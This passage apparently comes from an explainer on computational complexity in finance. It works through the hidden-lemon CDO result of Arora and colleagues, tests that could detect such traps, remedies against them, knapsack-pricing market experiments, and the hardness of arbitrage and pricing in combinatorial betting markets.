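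Arora and colleagues illustrate this for a bank with δ = 0.9 whose portfolio would be worth N without lemons. Buyers think up to 20 percent of the classes may be lemons, and 10 percent actually are. The loss in the table is the bank's lost utility, as a percentage of N, compared with a world where everyone knows which loans are bad. The share sold follows from DeMarzo's formula and isn't given in the paper.

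| What the bank sells | Lowest value, value used | Share sold | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loans themselves | 0.80N, 0.90N | 31% | 6.23% |
| The senior tranche of a single CDO | 0.80N, 0.80N | 100% | about 1% |
| Many CDOs, to buyers with unlimited computing power | 0.75N, 0.76N | 88% | 2.34% |
| Many CDOs, to polynomial-time buyers | 0.60N, 0.80N | 6% | 8.54% |

If the bank sold nothing, it would lose 9 percent, so in the last row the market has nearly shut down. The bank would be better off selling the loans directly.

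The values in the last two rows are assumptions chosen to show the effect, not results of the model. The calculation for this bank, which has an average number of lemons, also uses the value that CDOs would have with no lemons. If its CDOs were worth 0.70N, halfway between the two extremes, the last figure would be about 7.5 percent, which is still worse than selling the loans directly.

The analysis also requires the bank to keep the same fraction of every CDO. In principle, a bank could signal which CDOs were sound by keeping more of some than of others. Arora and colleagues tried two schemes of this kind, including giving away all the lemons in a separate bundle, and found that neither helped. They conjecture that no such scheme does.

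### Putting in numbers

All of these results are asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens as portfolios become very large. Keith Irwin, a reader of the Princeton CITP post, objected that this doesn't establish anything about CDOs of the size banks actually sell. Barak agreed that he and his co-authors hadn't studied real derivatives thoroughly, but he thought the complications of real markets would only make the buyer's problem harder. The 2012 version claims more specifically that the constants are reasonable and most of the effects are already significant "at magnitude of thousands".

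We can test that on the example from earlier in this section. The calculations are not in the paper, but they use its formulas. With N = 10⁶, M = 10⁵, D = 10⁴ and n = 10⁴, the formulas without most of their constants give a lemon cost of nN/(2M√D), or 0.05n, for honest binary CDOs. (The 2 is in the paper's text but not in its table.) For trapped ones, with a trap of about 3,160 CDOs, they give n√(N/M), or 3.2n. The trap therefore appears to make lemons more than 60 times as costly.

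It depends on each trapped CDO having only √D = 100 extra lemons, which would raise its chance of failure to just 2 percent. To make failure nearly certain, the paper requires at least 6√D, or 600. The second condition then limits the trap to

m < (n/d²)·√(MD²/N) = (10⁴/360,000) × 3,162 ≈ 88 CDOs.

So the trap must shrink from about 3,160 CDOs to 88. Each pays about 4.85 when it doesn't fail, so the trap costs buyers about 430, or 0.04n. That is less than a seventieth of the original figure and no more than the formula's cost for honest pooling. (The formula uses n for the size of the lemon group, which is really 2n. Correcting this would double the limit to about 176.)

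Even this smaller trap doesn't meet all the conditions that an appendix to the paper lists for avoiding detection. One of them guards against algorithms that compare how densely connected the patch and the whole graph are, relative to their sizes:

log d / log m < log D / log M.

With 600 lemons in each trapped CDO, this condition requires a trap of at least 2,970 CDOs. The other allows 88, or 176 at most, so no trap satisfies both. If D and the ratios between N, M and n stay the same, the two conditions become compatible only when the number of asset classes reaches somewhere between 10 and 100 billion.

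The honest CDOs in the example can fail too. If 20,000 of the million classes are lemons, an honestly shuffled CDO contains about 200 of them. It averages 5,100 defaults, only one standard deviation below the limit, so it fails 16 percent of the time. The lemon cost of honest pooling is then about 7.6n, far above the formula's 0.05n. Raising the limit to 5,250 defaults lowers that cost to about 0.06n, but a trapped CDO then needs 800 lemons, and the largest permitted trap falls to 49 CDOs.

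Including the constants reduces the cost of a trap in binary CDOs by a factor of about 72, to n√(N/M)/72. This exceeds n only if there are more than 5,000 asset classes per CDO. For the cost of honest pooling to also stay below n, each CDO must contain more than six million loans. Using 2n in the formula reduces these numbers to about 1,300 classes and 420,000 loans, which are still very large.

The remark about thousands is easier to defend if it means only that a trap costs more than honest pooling. By the same formulas, ignoring the density condition, a trap costs more once D exceeds about 1,300 times N/M. Each CDO would then need about 1,300 loans if there were as many CDOs as classes, and about 13,000 in the example. But the trap would be tiny in a market like the one described in the Princeton CITP post, which has 1,000 CDOs made from 1,000 asset classes. Even if 200 of those classes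 were lemons, the second condition would limit the trap to two CDOs, or five with the doubled limit.

A trap that breaks these conditions may still be hard to find. The conditions describe when certain algorithms stop working as portfolios grow, and the best of those algorithms run in polynomial time but can still be too slow for a large portfolio. Barak noted in his comment that, in practice, people valued CDOs by Monte Carlo simulation, which generates random defaults, averages the results, and misses planted patches. A bank could therefore have fooled real buyers with a much larger trap than the theory allows.

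A seller could also cheat in simpler ways that don't depend on a computationally hard problem. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that Goldman Sachs had worked with the short-seller Paulson to pick especially bad mortgages for a CDO called Abacus. According to Arora and colleagues, the two banks that bought tranches of it didn't know how Goldman had chosen the assets, and lost almost $1 billion within months.

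## Can hidden bad loans be detected, deterred or designed away?

A booby trap makes some CDOs draw on the same asset classes more often than they would by chance. An appendix to *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* describes four polynomial-time tests for this overlap, but all of them require a list of what the bank put into every CDO it sold, which real buyers don't have.

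In the last section's example, a bank sorts loans from N = 1,000,000 asset classes into M = 100,000 CDOs of D = 10,000 loans each. Up to 2n = 20,000 classes are lemons, and the bank puts d = 600 lemons into each of m trapped CDOs.

### Four tests

The most obvious checks are to count the loans in each CDO and the CDOs that each class appears in. These find nothing, because the bank puts the same number of loans in every CDO and every class in the same number of CDOs.

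A buyer can instead count how many classes each pair of CDOs has in common. An honest pair shares D²/N = 100 classes on average, with a standard deviation of D/√N = 10. Two trapped CDOs share about d²/2n = 18 more. The paper, which uses n for the size of the lemon group here, shows that this test succeeds when

d²/n > √(D² log N / N),

because the trapped pairs then come top of the list. In the example they don't. An excess of 18 is less than two standard deviations, and there are five billion pairs, so more than a hundred million honest ones share at least that many by chance.

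Counting four-cycles combines the evidence from all the pairs. A four-cycle is two CDOs and two classes, with each CDO linked to both classes. Two CDOs that share k classes form k(k − 1)/2 four-cycles, so pairs with an unusually large overlap add many to the total. An honest portfolio has about M²D⁴/4N² four-cycles, and a trap adds about m²d⁴/4n². Arora and colleagues calculate that the test works when m⁴d⁸/n⁴ is far larger than M³D⁷/N⁴.

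Their calculation treats each line as a separate coin toss, so the total number of lines varies, which causes most of the noise. The bank's portfolio has fixed totals, so the count is more sensitive there and works once (md²/n)² exceeds MD²/N. The dense subgraph assumption limits the size of a trap to exactly this threshold.

In the example, a trap at the limit of 176 CDOs raises the four-cycle count by half a standard deviation, while a trap of 500 CDOs raises it by four standard deviations, which a buyer would notice. The count takes about 5 × 10¹¹ steps, which a machine performing a billion steps a second would finish in under ten minutes, so buyers with the full list could run this test.

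Semidefinite programming, a method for bounding quantities that are hard to compute exactly, gives an upper limit on the number of lines between any m CDOs and any n classes. For a random portfolio the limit is about √(Dmn), so the method detects a trap if its md lines exceed that, or equivalently if md² > Dn. The four-cycle count needs only md² > Dn√(M/N), so when there are ten classes per CDO it finds traps about a third as large. But the semidefinite bound holds for any portfolio, so an honest bank could use it to prove that its CDOs contain no very large trap. Arora and colleagues warn that banks may find the method too slow.

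The last test uses log-density, the logarithm of the average number of lines per point divided by the logarithm of the number of points. A patch of 100 points with 10 lines each has a log-density of ½, the same as a graph of a million points with 1,000 lines each. An algorithm by Bhaskara and colleagues finds any patch whose log-density is higher than the whole graph's. It wasn't designed for networks with two rows of points, but as a precaution Arora and colleagues require their traps to have a lower log-density than the whole graph. No trap in the example can meet both this requirement and the four-cycle limit.

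### Is the problem still thought to be hard?

*Technical Perspective*, a commentary published alongside the derivatives result in *Communications of the ACM* in 2011, warned that the dense subgraph assumption might be false. Nobody has proved the assumption since, but theorists have shown that particular families of algorithms can't solve closely related problems.

One such family is low-degree polynomials. If each possible line in a graph is recorded as 1 when present and 0 when absent, the number of lines is a polynomial of degree 1 and the number of four-cycles is a polynomial of degree 4. For many problems of this type, the best known fast algorithms do no better than polynomials whose degree is about the logarithm of the input size. *Detecting Arbitrary Planted Subgraphs in Random Graphs* (2025) explains that the method depends on the hypothesis that no polynomial-time algorithm does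 better than these polynomials. Their failure on a problem is therefore good evidence that the problem is hard, but not proof.

The precise thresholds are known for a graph with one row of N points. Let the chance of a line be N^(−β) in general and N^(−α) inside a hidden patch of N^γ points. Dhawan, Mao and Wein (2023), in *Detection of Dense Subhypergraphs by Low-Degree Polynomials*, showed that when the patch has more than √N points, low-degree tests can detect it if

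α < β/2 + 2(γ − ½)

and can't if α is larger. Finding out which points belong to the patch is harder. According to *Computational Barriers to Estimation from Low-Degree Polynomials* (2020), low-degree methods can do that only if

α < β/2 + γ − ½.

In a graph of a million points with about 10,000 lines each, a buyer can detect that a patch of 10,000 points exists once each point in it has about 10 extra lines, but can tell which points are in it only once each has about 100. These figures ignore constant factors.

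The easy way to detect a trap is to count all the lines in the graph, but a bank can prevent this by fixing its totals. When there are equal numbers of CDOs and classes, both overall and inside the trap, the limit in the dense subgraph assumption becomes d² < D, which is also the threshold for finding the patch. So the assumption is effectively that once the totals match, noticing a trap is as hard as finding it.

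There is less evidence for that than for the hardness of finding patches. *Reducibility and Computational Lower Bounds for Problems with Planted Sparse Structure* (2018) studies a similar model in which counting lines doesn't help. But none of these results covers the bank's exact problem, which has two rows of different sizes and fixed totals in both.

Later work has also sharpened the constants. *Low-degree lower bounds via almost orthonormal bases* (2025) reports that low-degree methods can't find the patch when each of its points has fewer than about 0.6√D extra lines, and that finding it is probably feasible above that threshold. A trapped CDO needs about 6√D lemons, ten times as many. A trap with as many CDOs as lemon classes would therefore be easy to find, so the bank has to use far fewer CDOs than lemon classes to hide it.

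*Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Densest k-Subgraph* (Jones, Potechin and colleagues, 2023) shows that sum-of-squares algorithms, a powerful extension of semidefinite programming, also fail on a version of the problem. But the result covers only patches of at most √N points, and the bank's traps have to be larger. It also concerns proving that a graph has no dense patch, which Dhawan and colleagues point out can be harder than telling whether somebody planted one. For larger patches, they expect such proofs to become feasible at the same threshold as finding the patch. These proofs matter most to an honest bank, which would like to show that its CDOs are clean.

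The survey *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) describes the low-degree thresholds for both detecting and finding a patch as matching the best known algorithms. *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (April 2026) still calls the gap between detecting and finding one a conjecture. Neither paper mentions an algorithm that would break the assumption, so the traps it covers are still thought to be hard for very large portfolios.

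### Looking again after the defaults

Buyers learn more once loans start to default. In the simplest version of the model, lemons always default, but the chance that all 1,000 loans in a good class default is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so any class that defaults completely is a lemon class. Once buyers know the lemon classes, they can easily check whether the bank concentrated them in a few CDOs.

Failed CDOs can also reveal the trap. If the limit on defaults is so high that an honest CDO almost never fails, nearly all the failures will be trapped CDOs. A bank that wants to avoid detection has to set the limit low enough that some honest CDOs fail too.

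It also needs lemons that don't stand out. Arora and colleagues suggest giving each class its own default rate, spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8 for good classes and between 0.5 and 0.8 for lemons. Lemons still do damage because their rates average 0.65, compared with 0.5 for good classes, but half of the good classes have rates in the lemon range. In the example, buyers who learned every class's rate could rule out 490,000 classes. Of the 510,000 left, about 1 in 25 would be a lemon.

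Using these milder lemons makes a trap harder to find after the defaults but easier to find before the sale, a drawback for the bank that the paper doesn't work out. Replacing a good loan with a milder lemon adds only 0.15 expected defaults instead of 0.5, so a trapped CDO needs 2,000 lemons to add as many expected defaults as 600 did before. The limit on the number of trapped CDOs is inversely proportional to the square of the number of lemons in each, so it falls from 176 to about 16.

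The paper's Theorem 10 is about finding a trap after loans have defaulted. It uses a different kind of network, in which each CDO has a random number of loans, averaging D, and the bank adds the trap's lines on top. Suppose no fast algorithm can find the trap in such a network, or any other patch of the same size with a comparable number of lines. Then the search remains hard in a network with twice as many classes and twice as many loans per CDO, even when buyers know which classes defaulted and those include every class in the trap.

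To see why, take the original network and mark all its classes as defaulted. Then add an equal number of new classes, mark them as having paid, connect them to the CDOs at random, and shuffle everything. Anyone who could find the trap in the larger network could use this method to find it in the original. Knowing the outcomes lets buyers discard the half of the classes that paid, but finding the trap among the rest is as hard as the original problem.

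Theorem 11 applies this to classes with overlapping default rates. It requires that, at every rate, the probability density for good classes be at least half the density for lemons, and the ranges above meet this condition. If the search problem in Theorem 10 is hard, a bank can design CDOs with a trap that raises the lemon cost and that buyers can't find even after the defaults.

Neither theorem shows that buyers can't detect that a trap exists. In this network the added lines change how many lines each point has, which Arora and colleagues say makes it easy to tell a rigged portfolio from a random one. They also don't prove that the dense subgraph assumption implies that the search is hard, and they only sketch the proof of Theorem 10.

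In Princeton's announcement, *Financial instruments could be spiked with unfindable risks*, Schultz (2009) went further and wrote that buyers might be unable to detect the manipulation either at the time of sale or after losing money. Princeton CITP added that this would make it hard to get recourse in court. But a buyer who can show that a portfolio wasn't random has some evidence of tampering, even if they can't tell which CDOs the bank rigged.

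### Fines, public randomness and retained shares

The contract could make the bank pay a large fine if anyone ever finds a dense patch. This works only for traps that somebody can find, and it creates a risk for honest banks. A bank that has to satisfy other constraints when it builds its CDOs might create a dense patch by accident, and a buyer who found it could then claim the fine.

Limiting the fine to a refund of the purchase price doesn't solve this. Suppose a buyer pays $80 for a CDO and discovers a dense patch. The buyer can keep quiet if the CDO does well, or reveal the patch and get the $80 back if it fails.

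Another remedy is to have a trusted public authority generate the random numbers that assign loans to CDOs. A commenter at Princeton CITP made a similar suggestion, that the buyer and seller use a random number generator both could inspect. The bank must publish a fixed list of classes before anyone draws the numbers. If it can instead decide which class gets which label after seeing the random network, it can pick any 33 CDOs and fill each with 600 of its 20,000 lemon classes, using up nearly all of them.

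Zuckerman (2010), in *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives*, considers generating the numbers by applying a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably, to the current time. He objects that the seller could try many times, or different names for the assets, and use the most profitable result. With a fixed list, trying different times wouldn't help much. An honest CDO in the example contains about 200 lemons, and 600 would be 28 standard deviations higher, so even a million attempts wouldn't produce a trap.

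Requiring the bank to keep part of what it sells is a weaker remedy. Keeping the junior tranches doesn't protect buyers, as the last section explained. The bank could instead keep an equal slice of every senior tranche, but if it kept 5 percent, it would still get 95 percent of the gain from rigging them.

### Payoffs that are harder to shift

Arora and colleagues propose replacing the limit on total defaults with payoff functions that change only if the seller controls many more of the loans. A trap would then have to be so dense that known algorithms could find it. In their 2011 article, they say their full paper shows how to design such derivatives, but in the 2012 version they only outline the idea and promise the construction in a later paper.

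It isn't obvious what a useful payoff of this kind would look like. An extreme example is a security that pays if the number of defaults is even. As long as the pool contains at least one good loan with a 50% chance of paying, the security also has a 50% chance of paying, however many lemons the seller adds. Nobody can rig it, but it doesn't reduce the buyer's risk because its payoff is a coin toss.

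Zuckerman keeps ordinary tranches but takes away the bank's freedom to choose the pools. A regulator, or a bank that wants to attract buyers, publishes a particular network in advance. The bank can still decide where each of its classes goes in the network, but anyone can check that it used the published one. Mathematicians know how to build some networks that provably have no dense patches, even though checking an arbitrary network for them may be infeasible.

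He uses networks called expanders. If each class appears in C CDOs, a group of k classes fills Ck places, so it can appear in at most Ck different CDOs. In a good expander, every small group appears in at least (C − s)k different CDOs, where the shortfall s is much smaller than C. At least (C − 2s)k CDOs therefore contain exactly one class from the group.

Now suppose the group consists of ℓ lemon classes. Wherever the bank puts them, nearly all the affected CDOs contain a single lemon, and at most 2sℓ of the lemons' places are in CDOs with two or more. Only those places can make one arrangement better for the bank than another. If g is the difference in expected value between a good loan and a lemon, moving the lemons changes the total value of any given tranche, added up over all the CDOs, by at most

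2sℓg.

Without an expander, the corresponding bound is Cℓg. If 100 lemon classes each appear in 20 CDOs and the shortfall is 1, using an expander lowers the bound from 2,000g to 200g.

The result holds even when defaults share causes such as a recession or a fall in house prices, as long as defaults are independent once those causes are known. It also holds when lemons have some value.

It does require the number of lemon classes times C to be less than the number of CDOs, so that an average CDO contains less than one lemon. The running example is far from meeting this requirement, since 20,000 lemon classes with 1,000 loans each would fill 20 million places in 100,000 CDOs. Arora and colleagues' sample sizes for CDOs of CDOs also violate it.

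The explicit construction is also much weaker than the general theorem. For any α between 0 and 1, Zuckerman can build a network with

s = 2(2C)^α · log_C N · log_C M

that works for up to (sM/8C³)^α lemon classes. With a million classes and 100,000 CDOs, no choice of C and α improves on the simple bound for more than one lemon class. One lemon class does the same damage wherever the bank puts it, so the guarantee is worthless at that size. Most random networks are better expanders than this, but nobody knows an efficient way to certify that a given one is.

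The proof also requires that one loan can't reduce a tranche's value by more than the loan was worth. This isn't true of binary CDOs, which traps harm most. Zuckerman leaves CDOs of CDOs as an open problem.

### Objections to the result

Irwin, who questioned whether the result applies to CDOs of realistic size, also asked at Princeton CITP whether buyers could estimate a CDO's price well enough without an exact calculation. Under the hardness assumption, any estimate accurate enough to separate rigged portfolios from honest ones is also hard to compute. A rougher estimate is good enough only if the rigging does little damage.

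A more serious objection is that banks don't assemble CDOs at random. Arora and colleagues reply that sellers try to build diversified pools, and that a random network represents what buyers hope they are getting. This assumption is reasonable for studying how a trap could work, but it makes the hardness result less relevant to real pools. If a bank's CDOs follow a known pattern, a buyer might find a trap by looking for departures from it. But a pattern can also give the bank an innocent explanation for a dense patch, such as having bought many loans from one regional lender.

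Defaults are also correlated, as the 2008 crisis showed. The paper answers that the correlation between different classes usually comes from a common factor, such as the state of the housing market, which investors can hedge with a price index. The remaining risk is close to independent across classes.

Suppose the common factor moves the average default rate up or down by 2 percentage points, which is 200 defaults in a pool of 10,000. The standard deviation of the number of defaults rises from 50 to about 206, and a trapped CDO needs roughly 2,500 lemons instead of 600. The largest hidden trap then shrinks from 176 CDOs to about 10. Buying a separate hedge doesn't remove the common factor's effect, because a binary CDO's limit counts all defaults, whatever caused them. To remove it, the limit would have to move with the index.

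Buyers can also protect themselves by paying less or refusing to buy. *Technical Perspective* says that buyers are either fooled or know not to trust sellers. Distrust leads to the near-shutdown of the market described in the last section, but buyers don't seem to have been so cautious before the crisis. Zuckerman cites more than $500 billion in CDOs issued in 2006, and more than $100 billion in 2014, after the market had collapsed and partly recovered.

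No study has measured how much money, if any, buyers have lost to traps of this kind. "Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products" says that measuring these losses would be difficult because there is no public record of firms' derivative trades, and because a well-designed trap may be hard to find even afterwards. The paper describes its simple model as a first step, and warns that better models of default wouldn't remove the problem, since buyers in the model already know the true default rates.

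Hidden traps are also hard to detect because their effect is likely to be small. In the running example, the largest trap that stays within the assumption's limit costs buyers between 0.1 and 0.2 percent of the portfolio's value. Arora and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Bernardo and Cornell in which sophisticated investment banks' valuations of the same product differed by as much as 17 percent. An economist who had only prices couldn't separate the cost of a hidden trap from ordinary disagreement of that size. Records of how a bank chose its loans would be better evidence, and the allegations about Goldman Sachs's Abacus deal concerned that kind of choice.

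## Do prices get worse when the answer is harder to compute?

Economists rarely know what real securities are worth, so they can't easily tell whether a difficult calculation has distorted a price. In a laboratory, the experimenter can choose the calculation and work out the right price beforehand. Betting markets offer a partial substitute outside the laboratory, because logic limits which combinations of prices for related bets can be correct.

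### Trading the answer to a puzzle

Bossaerts, Bowman and colleagues (2018), in *Asset Pricing under Computational Complexity*, had 78 students at the University of Melbourne trade securities whose value depended on the solution to a knapsack problem, where the aim is to find the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Each of the four sessions had 18 or 20 traders and used the same five puzzles of 10 to 12 items. Each item had its own security, which paid $1 if the item belonged to the best set and nothing if it didn't.

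Everyone saw all the values and weights, so nobody had inside information. Each trader started a round with 25 Australian dollars and 12 shares, and had up to 15 minutes to trade while trying out knapsacks in a separate program. The program totaled each knapsack's value and weight but didn't show whether it was the best one. Twelve items have only 4,096 combinations, which a laptop could check in an instant, but the students had to search by hand.

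The experimenters measured difficulty with Sahni-k, the number of items a solver must choose correctly before the greedy method can find the rest. The greedy method fills a knapsack by adding items in order of value per unit of weight. In the earlier portfolio example, it wrongly picks asset A instead of B and C. An investor who starts with B and then uses the greedy method can no longer afford A and adds C, which is the right answer, so Sahni-k is 1. With 12 items and a Sahni-k of 4, there are 495 possible starting sets to try.

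Bossaerts and colleagues treated each security's last price as a measure of how strongly traders believed its item belonged in the best knapsack. A computer then filled 10,000 knapsacks by drawing items at random, favouring those with higher prices. The score is the average share of items correctly included or left out.

| Sahni-k | Score of market prices |
|---|---|
| 0 | 78% |
| 1 | 68% |
| 2 | 64% |
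| 3 | 57% |
| 4 | 52% |

The share of participants who solved the puzzle also fell, from 60 percent on the easiest to 6 percent, or five people, on the hardest. If between a third and a half of the items belong in the best knapsack, picking the right number of items at random classifies 50 to 56 percent of all items correctly, on average. Compared with that baseline, prices on the hardest puzzle contained almost no information about the answer. In one round, worthless shares in an item that didn't belong traded between 25 and 95 cents and finished at 60 cents.

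### Did the average trader really beat the market?

The knapsacks that participants submitted scored higher on average than the market's in all five puzzles, and the difference was statistically significant in three. Bossaerts and colleagues had predicted this because a person who uses the greedy method can do worse with more items to choose from. Suppose a knapsack holds a weight of 2, and the items are worth 2, 3.5 and 1, with weights of 1, 2 and 1. The greedy method packs the first and third items, for a total of 3. Without the first item, it packs the second, for a total of 3.5.

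They argue that prices that behaved this way would let somebody make a riskless profit, so market prices can't follow the methods that work well for individuals. Prices should instead move as though a single trader were trying knapsacks at random, which is much slower. The prices in the experiment looked consistent with this. But nobody in the experiment could trade the same puzzle with an item removed, so it isn't clear which riskless trade would have kept prices from following the greedy method.

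The scoring offers a simpler explanation. Each participant submitted one knapsack, while the computer drew the market's knapsacks at random. Suppose there are ten items of equal weight, and the four that belong in the best knapsack trade at 70 cents while the other six trade at 40. Picking the four most expensive securities would give the exact answer, but the random draws would score only about 61 percent, because the six wrong items together would be drawn nearly as often as the four right ones. So the low scores show that prices were far from $0 and $1, but a better way of reading the prices might have recovered a better solution.

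The scoring rule was the same for every puzzle, so it doesn't obviously explain why the market did worse on harder ones. A bigger concern is that there was only one puzzle at each level of Sahni-k, so some other difference between the five puzzles could explain part of the decline.

It is also a reason for caution about the finding that the size of the search space made no difference. The finding is plausible because the greedy method takes one pass through the items whether there are 80 ways to fill the knapsack or 400. *How Humans Solve Complex Problems* (Murawski and Bossaerts, 2016) had already shown that people do worse on knapsack problems that are harder by computer science's measures. But the evidence for the finding is a statistically insignificant slope of less than 0.001 per additional knapsack. A slope of −0.0005 would fit that description and still lower the market's performance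 by 15 percentage points over 300 knapsacks.

### Why more traders didn't fix the prices

If each trader receives an independent signal that is right 70 percent of the time, averaging many signals soon gives the right answer. Good guesses about a knapsack problem don't combine this way, because a good guess may have nothing in common with the best answer. In the portfolio example, the second-best answer is to buy A alone, and the best answer doesn't include A.

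Bossaerts and colleagues illustrate the difference with a puzzle that has 82 ways to fill the knapsack. Listing them all takes 82 steps. Somebody who tries them at random, with no record of which ones they have already tried, needs about 245 attempts for a 95 percent chance of hitting the best. (The paper says about 400.)

At least one participant in each session did find the best knapsack. Those who found it earned an average of $8.21 per puzzle from trading, compared with $5.11 for everyone else. But they may not have known they were right. It's easy to show that one knapsack beats another, but there is no comparably quick way to show that a knapsack is the best one possible. They also couldn't sell shares they didn't own, which made it hard to push down the price of a wrong item. And their money was limited, since with 20 traders and 12 securities, $25 was enough to buy every share of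 about two securities at 60 cents a share.

The extra $3.10 is like the reward that Grossman and Stiglitz said informed traders need. In older experiments, by contrast, each trader held part of the information and only had to combine it with what others knew, and prices revealed so much that participants refused to pay for information. The contrast may be less sharp, though, because Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2020) note in *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information* that recent experiments have cast doubt on how robust the classic result is.

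Even these poor prices helped some people. Participants who had put a wrong item in their knapsack in the first two minutes were more likely to take it out if its security traded at a low price, especially when trading in that security was heavy. Bossaerts and colleagues also cite a 2009 experiment by Meloso and others in which more people solved knapsack problems when they could trade than when they competed for a prize.

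### One security instead of twelve

The 2018 paper ends with a guess that a separate security for each item is the best way for traders to share what they know. Three later experiments, which Bossaerts, Bowman and colleagues (2024) published in *Resource allocation, computational complexity, and market design*, suggested otherwise. Markets with a full set of securities again produced noisy prices, but markets with a single, carefully chosen security for each puzzle produced accurate prices and spread knowledge of the solution much better. An earlier draft, *Computational Complexity and Asset Pricing* (2019), explains that the idea for the single security came from oracles, imaginary devices in computer science that answer a particular kind of question in one step.

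Both designs used a knapsack problem, so how bad the price will be depends on what people can trade as well as on how hard the value is to compute.

*How Computational Complexity Can Restore General Equilibrium in Markets with Indivisible Goods* (Bossaerts, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sahni-k tracks price quality in both the 2009 experiment and the 2024 paper. Bossaerts worked on all these studies, so they aren't independent replications.

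Their own experiment, with 180 participants, suggests that difficulty can sometimes help a market. Suppose two buyers have $100 each and want the same bicycle, which both value at $150. At any price up to $100 both want to buy it, and at any higher price neither can afford it, so no price matches supply and demand. With several goods, buyers have to work out which bundle to buy. If that is hard, some will stop searching early and accept a worse bundle, which leaves the better ones for others. In the experiment, prices tended to settle where choosing a bundle was hardest, and buyers who started with the same tastes and budgets ended up with bundles of clearly different value. But there were only three goods, and so eight bundles, and the difficulty came from mental effort under time pressure rather than from exponential growth.

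Some kinds of complexity don't make prices worse. In Fattinger's *Trading Complex Risks*, traders had imperfect knowledge of a complicated distribution of dividends. Individual trades became noisier, but market outcomes stayed in line with the theory he was testing, which allows for traders who dislike complexity. Errors in estimating a probability can average out across traders, which is often not true of wrong answers to a knapsack problem.

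### Bets that depend on one another

Suppose three horses, A, B and C, race, and people can bet that one will beat another. The table shows which of three such bets win in each possible finishing order, leaving out ties.

| Order | A beats B | B beats C | C beats A | Winning bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| A, C, B | yes | no | no | 1 |
| B, A, C | no | yes | no | 1 |
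| B, C, A | no | yes | yes | 2 |
| C, A, B | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| C, B, A | no | no | yes | 1 |

One or two of the bets always win, never all three. If each bet pays $1, the three prices must add up to between $1 and $2. Now suppose three different people each offer 70 cents for one of the bets. None of these prices is unreasonable, and any two of them are consistent with each other. But somebody who accepts all three takes in $2.10 and pays out at most $2, for a certain profit of at least 10 cents. This is arbitrage, a profit that doesn't depend on what happens. (Logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, applies the same idea to bets on theorems.)

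*Betting on Permutations* (Chen, Fortnow and colleagues, 2007) studies an auctioneer who wants to accept a set of bets without risking a loss, which is equivalent to finding arbitrage among them. Maymin cited its result that this is NP-hard for bets of the form "A beats B". Suppose every bet pays $1. To be sure of not losing money, the auctioneer has to know which finishing order makes the most bets win. There are six possible orders with three horses but about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ with 20, and finding that order is a well-known NP-hard problem.

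Small inconsistencies are still easy to find. Twenty horses have only 2,280 loops of three like the one in the example, and a computer can check them all immediately. Arbitrage is hard to find only when it requires combining many bets.

The same paper gives a fast algorithm for "subset bets", which are bets that one horse will finish in any of several positions, or that any of several horses will finish in one position. Suppose the auctioneer has three bets that each pay $1: that A finishes first or second, that B finishes first, and that A or C finishes first. The auctioneer can use a grid to record how much it would owe for each horse finishing in each position.

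| Horse | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2 | $1 | $0 |
| B | $1 | $0 | $0 |
| C | $1 | $0 | $0 |

Each finishing order corresponds to a choice of one cell from each row and column, and the auctioneer owes the total of those cells. The largest possible total here is $2, so if three bettors paid 70 cents each, the auctioneer would again be certain to profit. Finding the largest total is an example of the assignment problem, which a manager also faces when giving each worker a different job. Computers can solve it quickly even for thousands of rows, without listing every finishing order.

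The grid works because a subset bet can win through only one cell, so the payouts for each cell can be added up. If a bettor can choose any set of cells, such as "A finishes first or B finishes second", two of those cells can win together while the bet still pays only once. *Parimutuel Betting on Permutations* (2008) shows that finding the outcome that satisfies the most bettors is then NP-hard, by a reduction from a version of satisfiability.

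The fast algorithm also assumes that the auctioneer can accept part of a bet. *Permutation Betting Markets*, by Ghodsi, Mahini and colleagues, settled a question that the 2007 paper had left open. It showed that no fast algorithm can get close to the auctioneer's best guaranteed revenue on subset bets, presumably when the auctioneer must take each bet whole or refuse it. It also gave a fast method for the simpler case in which each bet names one horse and one position.

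### Quoting a price is harder than matching bets

Many betting markets use an automated market maker, a program that will always quote a price and take the other side of a bet. A standard design is Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule. Let q(ω) be the amount the program will owe if the finishing order is ω. Its price for a $1 bet is

price = Σ e^(q(ω)/b) over the orders where the bet wins ÷ Σ e^(q(ω)/b) over all orders,

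where b is a constant that controls how quickly prices move.

With three horses and no bets yet, every order has a weight of 1, so the price of "A finishes first" is 2/6, or 33 cents. Suppose b is 1 and somebody buys 0.69 of these bets. The two orders in which A wins now each have a weight of e^0.69, or about 2. The price rises to 4/8, or 50 cents, and the program adjusts related prices to match. For instance, "B finishes first" falls from 33 cents to 25. The design is attractive because all its prices stay consistent, so nobody can make a riskless profit from them.

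The sums have one term for every finishing order, so calculating them directly for 20 horses is impractical. Chen, Fortnow and colleagues prove in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) that no fast algorithm can compute them for subset bets unless one exists for a class of counting problems called #P. Solving a #P problem means counting the solutions to an NP problem, which is at least as hard as finding out whether there are any.

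An auctioneer can match these same subset bets quickly because it needs to find only the most expensive ordering, which the assignment method does. The market maker needs a total over all orderings, which is the permanent of the grid of weights, the same quantity as in the recent VP ≠ VNP result.

The same gap exists for bets on combinations of events such as "A happens or B happens". A computer can quickly decide whether any outcome satisfies every statement in a list of these two-part statements, but counting the outcomes that do is #P-hard. *Efficiency of Constant Log Utility Market Makers* (2025) shows that another type of automated market maker must solve a #P-hard problem to price such bets, even when each one involves only two events.

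These theorems concern the worst case. Eight horses have only 40,320 possible finishing orders, which a computer can add up immediately. An exchange can also avoid the calculation by opening separate markets for related questions and leaving traders to keep the prices consistent.

### How much arbitrage is there on Polymarket?

On Polymarket, a prediction market that settles its bets on a blockchain, users buy "YES" shares, which pay $1 if an event happens, and "NO" shares, which pay $1 if it doesn't. In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025) looked for arbitrage in markets that closed between April 2024 and April 2025, and estimated that traders had made about $40 million from it.

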